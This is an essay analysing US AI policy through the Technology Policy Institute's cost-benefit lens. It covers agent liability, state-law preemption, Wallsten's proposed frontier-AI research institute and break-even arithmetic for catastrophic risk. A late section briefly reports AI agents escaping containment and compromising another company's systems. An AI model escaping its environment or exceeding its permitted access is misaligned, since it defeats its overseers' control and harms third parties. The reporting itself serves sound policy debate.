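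There is a decent case for relying on existing law. *United States legal accountability for AI agents* (2026), a guide from the large law firm Baker McKenzie, reports that few American laws mention agents but that companies should expect to have to govern, monitor and explain what their agents do. Contracts that agents sign can be binding, partly because of a 2000 law on electronic signatures.

Liability for injuries is harder to assign. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* points out that tort law, which compensates people for injuries, traditionally looks for a clear causal link between human intent and the harm. An agent can do something nobody programmed or expected. If an AI travel agent cancels the wrong patient's medical flight, its developer and its user can both say they couldn't have foreseen it.

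An article in the Institute for Law & AI's collection proposes a fix within existing law. American courts consider whether a harm was foreseeable when they decide whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the breach was closely enough connected to the injury to be its legal cause. Under the article's proposal, courts would decide duty using clear categories that favor injured people, and would examine the facts in detail only for breach and causation. Cases could then get past the question of duty without every developer becoming liable for everything its agent does. TPI usually likes ex post remedies of this sort, although a broader duty could also discourage some products.

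Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a 2026 bill, relies more on ex ante rules. It would require agents to work within limits the user has authorized and can revoke, and to keep records of what they do. In its summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presents the bill partly as a way to let start-ups compete with the largest technology companies. The office also says that an agent with access to someone's email and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner," that is, loyally to the user.

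Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, sees a danger that platforms will use agents to control what people do, and hope that independent agents will help people get around manipulative websites. Both are market failure arguments, the first about monopoly and the second about missing information. Senator Warner's bill would have NIST identify technical standards for how agents and platforms interact, which fits TPI's advice fairly well. The bill's authorization and record-keeping rules would still have to pass a cost-benefit test.

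### State laws and preemption

AI rules in the United States have come mainly from outside Congress. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted more than 100 new AI laws across more than half the states by July 1 of that year. The dispute in Washington, D.C. is over preemption, where federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* describes the rationale as ensuring consistency and giving Congress time to write a national framework. Supporters later cut the proposed ban to five years, exempted generally applicable laws and tied it to new money from a federal broadband program, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

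President Trump called for a single federal standard that November and issued an executive order the next month. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set up a national framework. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, Jung (2026) argues that any such bill needs support from both parties to pass.

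TPI has said little about this. The March 2025 comments urge the government to "address" a "fragmented patchwork" of state and federal rules, without saying how. In a March 2026 TPI post, Wallsten listed preempting state laws among the "real issues" that a new White House framework dealt with. Its inclusion in the list doesn't show that he endorses the framework's approach, and neither text specifies which state laws should be preempted or what should replace them.

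As evidence of a patchwork, the 2025 comments cite more than 1,400 state and federal bills in about two years. But most bills do not become law. The Institute for Law & AI counts over 1,200 state bills introduced in 2025 and almost 150 enacted, or about one in eight. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026) adds that the vast majority of the 2025 bills were harmless, such as those creating study committees. The burden also depends on how much the laws differ. Complying with the same disclosure rule in ten states may cost a company little more than complying in one, while contradictory rules in two states may force it to build two products.

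TPI's principles can support both federal and state rules. If California's rules change a product that is also sold in Ohio, Ohioans bear some of the cost without having a vote, which is a reason for federal law. But differences between state laws produce the evidence that TPI says is missing. The study of apps under the GDPR had no control group because the law covered every app with European users. If Colorado regulates hiring software and Utah doesn't, economists can compare the two states. A moratorium on state laws with no federal rule to replace them would end many of those comparisons.

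The 2025 plan to use broadband money also conflicted with TPI's own advice. Only months earlier, Wallsten and colleagues had asked the government to return broadband programs to their core mission and complained that officials kept adding unrelated requirements.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) takes a middle position, judging universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now". It suggests that Congress start with national security risks and perhaps transparency, but says state experiments with transparency may be valuable in the near term. This seems closer to TPI's stated method than a general ban on state laws would be, since it matches the level of government to the problem and leaves room to learn from state experiments.

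### Harms that already exist

Many opponents of preemption think arguments about stifled innovation miss the point. At an event covered in Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Threaten Worker Safety* (2026), advocates warned that a federal law could cap protections instead of setting a minimum. Crystal Weise of the AFL-CIO labor federation's Tech Institute said that limiting state authority would leave workers exposed to risks that were already materializing. AI Now Institute's *Fight Federal Preemption to Preserve Local and State Authority over AI Regulation* argues that AI is expanding the power of bosses over workers and of landlords over tenants.

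On this view, asking for more evidence favors whoever already benefits from the technology. Companies hold most of the evidence, and the people they hurt may not know that software was involved. Waiting can also make later action harder. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites the political economist Steven Callander's argument that regulators of a new industry are in a race, because the industry gains political power while they are still learning. The paper is about developing advanced AI, but the argument applies at least as well to companies selling AI products.

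TPI could reply that it doesn't oppose action on demonstrated harms. The 2025 comments say policymakers should take potential harms seriously, and Wallsten writes that for particular applications "we have the tools and often existing laws and institutions."

A tenant-screening case supports his argument. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who had a housing voucher, was refused an apartment in 2021 after the screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. She and others sued under fair housing and consumer protection laws that don't mention AI. In 2024 SafeRent, which denied wrongdoing, settled for more than $2 million and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers in this way unless outside experts validated the method.

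But the settlement took three years, and Louis could sue only because she learned about the screening from her rejection notice. Federal credit reporting law requires landlords to notify applicants when a screening report contributes to a rejection. This ex ante disclosure rule helped ex post enforcement work. A similar notice for other automated decisions would cost little and would probably keep few products off the market, so by TPI's formula it wouldn't have to prevent much harm to be worthwhile.

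## Can the method handle the development of frontier AI?

The SafeRent case suited TPI's preference for acting after harm occurs, because the harm was limited and the company was still around to pay for it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could cause more harm than any company could pay for. In March 2026 Wallsten published a paper on how to govern the development of such models. He proposed a research institution rather than a new rule or leaving the matter to the market. The paper gives his own views, which aren't necessarily TPI's.

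### Why governance is difficult

Wallsten separates the development of AI from its uses, and he thinks existing law can handle most of the uses. Development is harder to regulate because AI's capabilities advance faster than any institution can describe them, and because the same model can help with drug research or with making a dangerous compound, depending on what the user asks. Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, nobody can take them back, and running the model costs far less than training it.

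Politics adds to the difficulty because governments see AI as essential to their economic and military strength, so any rule that slows development comes under constant pressure. Wallsten lists the results, including the veto of California's SB 1047, the revocation of President Biden's executive order and a series of international summits whose ambitions shrank between 2023 and 2025. Voluntary promises have also weakened. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic dropped its categorical commitment not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards, citing competitive pressure.

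Wallsten's main complaint, though, is that too little is known. Even "AI safety" has at least four meanings, from making a system pursue its intended goals to designing the institutions that oversee developers. Few studies have tested whether a summit or a code of conduct changed what any developer did. Ways of verifying an international agreement, such as tracking chips or monitoring for the electricity use of large training runs, are mostly still proposals. Game theorists have modeled AI races in which teams trade safety for speed, but they had little data to support their models.

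He therefore lists questions that nobody can yet answer. Could partial verification support a partial agreement, as it did with nuclear weapons? When does competition make AI safer, for instance by letting outsiders inspect open models? When do controls backfire, for instance by driving developers abroad? Which risks can't be stopped during development, so that society should prepare for them instead? He writes that "we don't yet know what, if anything, to govern," which leaves open the option of governing nothing, the answer TPI's economists usually favor.

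### The institution

Wallsten's model is the RAND Corporation, which worked out much of American nuclear strategy after the Second World War. Its analysts developed ideas such as second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after being attacked, which gives an enemy much less reason to attack first. Wallsten stresses that he is comparing the research effort, not the size of the danger. He also admits that RAND's assumption of rational behavior contributed to disastrous errors in Vietnam, and that the same ideas might have emerged without RAND.

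The new institution would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and 20 to 30 visitors a year, on an annual budget of $11.62 million. It would be far from Washington, and the scholars would choose their own projects. They would publish models of competition between developers, scenarios for regulators, reports on failures and an annual assessment of whether companies' safety policies constrain their behavior. The institution would have no power to regulate. If its research hadn't informed any decision within five years, Wallsten says, the founders should redesign it or close it.

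Much of the design responds to failures at other institutions. The government renamed the US AI Safety Institute and changed its mission within two years. Oxford closed its Future of Humanity Institute in 2024. Wallsten thinks the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded and largely fund, tends to produce consensus instead of uncomfortable findings. He thinks any institution that depends on the goodwill of the organizations it studies will face the same pressure. TPI also depends on the goodwill of organizations it studies.

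His solution is for the AI companies to donate $250 million and give up all control over it, with no board seats, no veto and no way to take the money back. A 5% annual draw would yield $12.5 million, enough to cover the budget. His precedent is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds it through an irrevocable trust.

However, Meta first put $130 million into that trust and then added $150 million in 2022. An institution that will need a second gift has a reason to please its donor. Wallsten's institution would have the same problem at the start. It would open with a small founding gift and campaign for its endowment during its first two years, so it would be judging the companies' safety policies while asking them for $250 million. His budget appendix suggests adding money from foundations, government grants and members, which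 would help. But the Santa Fe Institute, his closest structural precedent, hoped for a $300 million endowment and still runs recurring deficits after forty years.

Wallsten also says the scholars wouldn't need access to companies' models or training data. That is reasonable for studying arms races or the history of regulation, but less convincing for the annual assessment. An outsider can read a safety policy and see that it lets the chief executive overrule the safety staff, but the evidence of whether this has happened is usually in the company's private records.

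### Reasons it might be wrong

In the paper's section on objections, Wallsten considers the concern that governing AI could entrench the largest companies, which can best afford to comply with rules. He replies that the institution's purpose would be to work out when governance helps and when it hurts. This is a good answer, since a research body imposes no compliance costs.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that many plans to control AI would in practice require control of computing in general. Wallsten's example is American export controls on AI chips. In 2025, at least $1 billion worth of restricted chips still reached China, at a 50% premium on the black market. Wallsten says the controls raise costs and cause delays, and the premium supports him, because nobody would pay it for chips that were easy to get. Mueller could still be right that governments will never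 be able to do much more than this.

Other researchers would adapt institutions that already work, such as the bodies that certify aircraft and ships. Wallsten answers that nobody understands competition in AI well enough to know which ones to copy, but he concedes that this is debatable. This reply seems to me his weakest.

A government could also learn by copying one of these institutions and measuring the result, as TPI recommends for other programs. Existing research centers could expand, too. Wallsten objects that these centers depend on short grants and have other missions, but longer grants would fix the first problem without a new campus.

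Klein and Patrick, of the Carnegie Endowment, prefer several bodies that each handle part of the problem. Wallsten says these bodies would still need a common vocabulary, and that there are not yet enough good researchers to staff them all. He notes that nuclear strategy came mainly from one institution, RAND. But that is a single case, and RAND's record in Vietnam is a fair argument for giving such an institution a rival.

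The last objection is that AI may not be one definable problem. Nuclear weapons were distinct objects held by a few governments, whereas AI has millions of users and a wide range of effects, so its governance may have to develop piecemeal, as the internet's did. Wallsten responds that an unnecessary institution would waste about $12 million a year, while the lack of a necessary one could cost far more and be much harder to fix.

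This comparison leaves out the institution's chance of success. Suppose that governing AI badly would cost the world $100 billion. Ten years of research would cost about $120 million, so it would be worth funding if it had more than a 0.12% chance (about one in 830) of preventing that loss. That threshold seems low, but almost any cheap proposal can meet it if the harm it addresses is large enough. The research also has to arrive in time. RAND's ideas took about fifteen years, and Wallsten expects his institution's basic frameworks in its fourth or fifth year.

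### Governing without a strategy

Wallsten published a companion post for the Technology Policy Institute on March 25, 2026, days after the White House released a four-page National Policy Framework for AI. In the framework, the White House asked Congress to address issues such as child safety, fraud and the energy costs of data centers. It opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI and did not mention testing frontier models or coordinating with other countries.

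Wallsten argued that the administration was already governing AI development. Export controls influence who can build advanced models, and permits for data centers affect where and how fast companies build them. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, so other developers could see how they might be penalized for similar commitments. He also gave as an example the change of the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

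He says some of these decisions "may be exactly right" and doesn't call any of them wrong. He objects that different officials made them under different pressures, with no way to tell whether they work together. This is a useful addition to TPI's method, which normally compares having a rule with not having it. Export controls that gain a year are worth more if someone uses that year to test models, so an analyst who values the controls and the testing separately can get both values wrong.

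He goes too far in reading the remaking of the AI Safety Institute as a judgment that testing frontier models before release is not the government's job. Developers can still voluntarily submit models to the remade institute, CAISI, as Third Way's *Check Before Launch* explains in arguing for mandatory review.

### A very large loss and a very small probability

TPI's usual sum can include a catastrophe. Here is an illustration with invented figures. A rule costs $50 billion a year, including the products it keeps off the market. It reduces the yearly probability of a disaster that would cost $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year. The rule breaks even when:

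**reduction in yearly probability = $50 billion ÷ $100 trillion = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points**

The rule would break even, with expected benefits equal to its $50 billion annual cost, if it cut the yearly probability by 0.05 percentage points, for example from 0.10% to 0.05%. If it cuts the probability by only 0.01 points, the expected benefit is $10 billion and society loses $40 billion a year. If it cuts it by 0.5 points, from a higher starting probability, the expected benefit is $500 billion and society gains $450 billion a year.

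Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these cases. A disaster with a yearly probability of 0.10% happens about once in 1,000 years, and one with a probability of 0.05% about once in 2,000. Even a century of safe operation would barely distinguish them, and AI will change long before then. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because houses burn down every day. For frontier AI, analysts have to rely on expert judgment, theory and smaller accidents that may not resemble the large one. They also have to guess how much the rule would change the probability.

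The size of the loss is also uncertain. If the disaster would cost $1,000 trillion, the break-even reduction falls to 0.005 points. An analyst who treats human extinction as an unlimited loss will approve any rule that reduces its probability, however expensive the rule is, so the arithmetic no longer helps to choose among rules.

Economists use the term deep uncertainty for cases where analysts can't agree on the probabilities. One approach is to choose the policy whose worst mistake is smallest. In the example, adopting the rule could waste $40 billion a year, while rejecting it could forgo $450 billion, so the government should adopt it. But if the rule could achieve a cut of at most 0.08 points, rejecting it would forgo only $30 billion, so the government should reject it. This approach doesn't require anyone to name a probability, but someone still has to decide which possibilities are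 realistic enough to include.

### Waiting, testing, preparing and restricting

The case for waiting rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. If regulators impose a rule that is hard to repeal and then learn that the danger was small, the rule's costs continue.

Suppose the $50 billion rule is equally likely to cut the yearly probability by 0.2 points or to do nothing, and researchers will know which within a year. The rule's expected benefit in that first year is $100 billion, so waiting loses $50 billion after subtracting the rule's cost. If the rule would be permanent, though, waiting also avoids a 50% chance of wasting $50 billion every year afterward, an expected saving of $25 billion a year. Ignoring interest, two years of those savings would offset the first-year loss, and waiting would be the better choice over any longer period. If Congress could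 easily repeal the rule, it would do better to adopt it now and drop it if it proved useless. The sunset provisions that TPI recommends therefore weaken the case for waiting.

Waiting also makes sense only if the harm can be undone or won't happen in the meantime. Wallsten points out that early rules can do lasting damage too by steering investment and talent onto a poor path. Both kinds of lasting harm belong in the analysis, but an industry on a poor path is more likely to recover than a society after a catastrophe.

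Testing before release is a middle option. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economists João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles model developers who profit from a new algorithm but don't bear all the harm it might cause others. Neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing produces the best outcome by itself. But when tests are cheap, combining mandatory testing with liability for harm comes close to it, even if developers can't pay for all the damage. Tests screen out some of the disasters that would bankrupt a developer, and liability gives the developer a reason to prevent the harms it could afford to pay for.

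This combines an ex ante rule with the ex post liability that TPI prefers. It works only if tests reveal the danger, and Wallsten doubts that anyone can test frontier models exhaustively, because what the models can do depends on how people use them. A review before release also does nothing about accidents inside the company during development.

Governments could instead prepare to act later. Wallsten's institution would help them know when to act, but they would also need the means to do so. Felstead (2026), writing in Lawfare, discusses an essay in which Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, with a way to verify that other developers had done the same. This option has value even if nobody uses it, but antitrust law might prevent competitors from agreeing to slow or pause.

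Restricting development now is the only response that could prevent a disaster in the next year or two without relying on tests. It also imposes the largest certain cost and does the most to block the products that TPI's economists worry about losing. The break-even example supports a restriction for someone who believes that the danger is high and that a restriction would reduce it. Someone who expects developers to move abroad would assume a much smaller reduction in the danger, and could reject the restriction while agreeing about how high the danger is.

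### Is the cost of inaction a form of precaution?

Wallsten's argument for his institution has the same structure as an argument for precaution. He argues for spending money now because of a serious harm that nobody has demonstrated, and he treats delay as damaging. If he had first required evidence of a problem, as TPI usually does, he would not have reached his comparison of the two mistakes.

Unlike precautionary rules, Wallsten's proposed institution would restrict nobody. Its donors would pay voluntarily, and its founders could close it. It also has an ordinary economic justification, because independent research benefits every developer and no single company can credibly supply it. Wallsten can therefore consistently propose it while opposing precautionary rules.

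Wallsten does accept an uncertain, unproven harm as a reason to act when acting costs little. A modest rule, such as one requiring developers to report serious accidents, might pass the same test. It would cost more than a research paper but far less than a ban, and it would supply some of the evidence he says is missing. Opposing it would require an estimate of its costs and benefits, not just a lack of proven harm.

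### Events since March 2026

Evidence of danger became more concrete within months. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) describes a marked change in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cybersecurity abilities, in April. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents. In a July case, according to LawAI, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

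These incidents satisfy TPI's demand for a demonstrated problem, at least for cybersecurity and containment. They are weaker evidence of the probability of a $100 trillion loss, because nobody knows how often a small escape would lead to a large one. They also support reporting rules and outside investigation. An investigator would need the company's records, but Wallsten's institution would operate without them.

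The government also made more of the separate decisions he had described. Days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, then its most capable public model, the government ordered the company to cut off access. The Washington Examiner op-ed *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* observed that there was no neutral way to settle whether the model was too dangerous to sell. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House's evaluation process had few safeguards against abuse and that Anthropic had to negotiate privately to have the export controls lifted. By July the administration was drafting voluntary standards and reportedly considering an independent regulator to vet models, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The administration's framework had opposed a new rulemaking body four months earlier.

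Some developers now want more regulation. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory testing and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc 2026). On December 1, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry 2026) described a similar appeal from Anthropic's chief executive. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold 2026) reported that AI companies also sought an antitrust exemption to let them slow development together, and that senators tried to add one to the annual defense bill. The administration objected that the exemption would entrench large companies, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Wallsten had raised the same objection in March. An agreement to slow development could reduce a shared danger and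 also protect the companies from competitors, so an economist would have to estimate both effects.

TPI has responded to parts of this. Its website lists, beside Wallsten's paper, a later post titled *The AI Labs Asked for a Waiver. Congress Should Ask for a Justification*, which puts the burden of proof on the companies in its title. TPI's Aspen Forum in August dealt mostly with more immediate problems. Wallsten moderated a panel on who should pay for AI's electricity, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *TPI Aspen Forum 2026*. Other sessions covered permits, competition and cybersecurity, and IEEE Techblog's *2026 TPI Aspen Forum* describes none on how to govern frontier development. But panelists warned that AI was starting to find long-dormant software flaws faster than people might fix them. They said the large developers were holding back such discoveries for now by limiting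 access to their most capable models, a precaution the companies had taken themselves.
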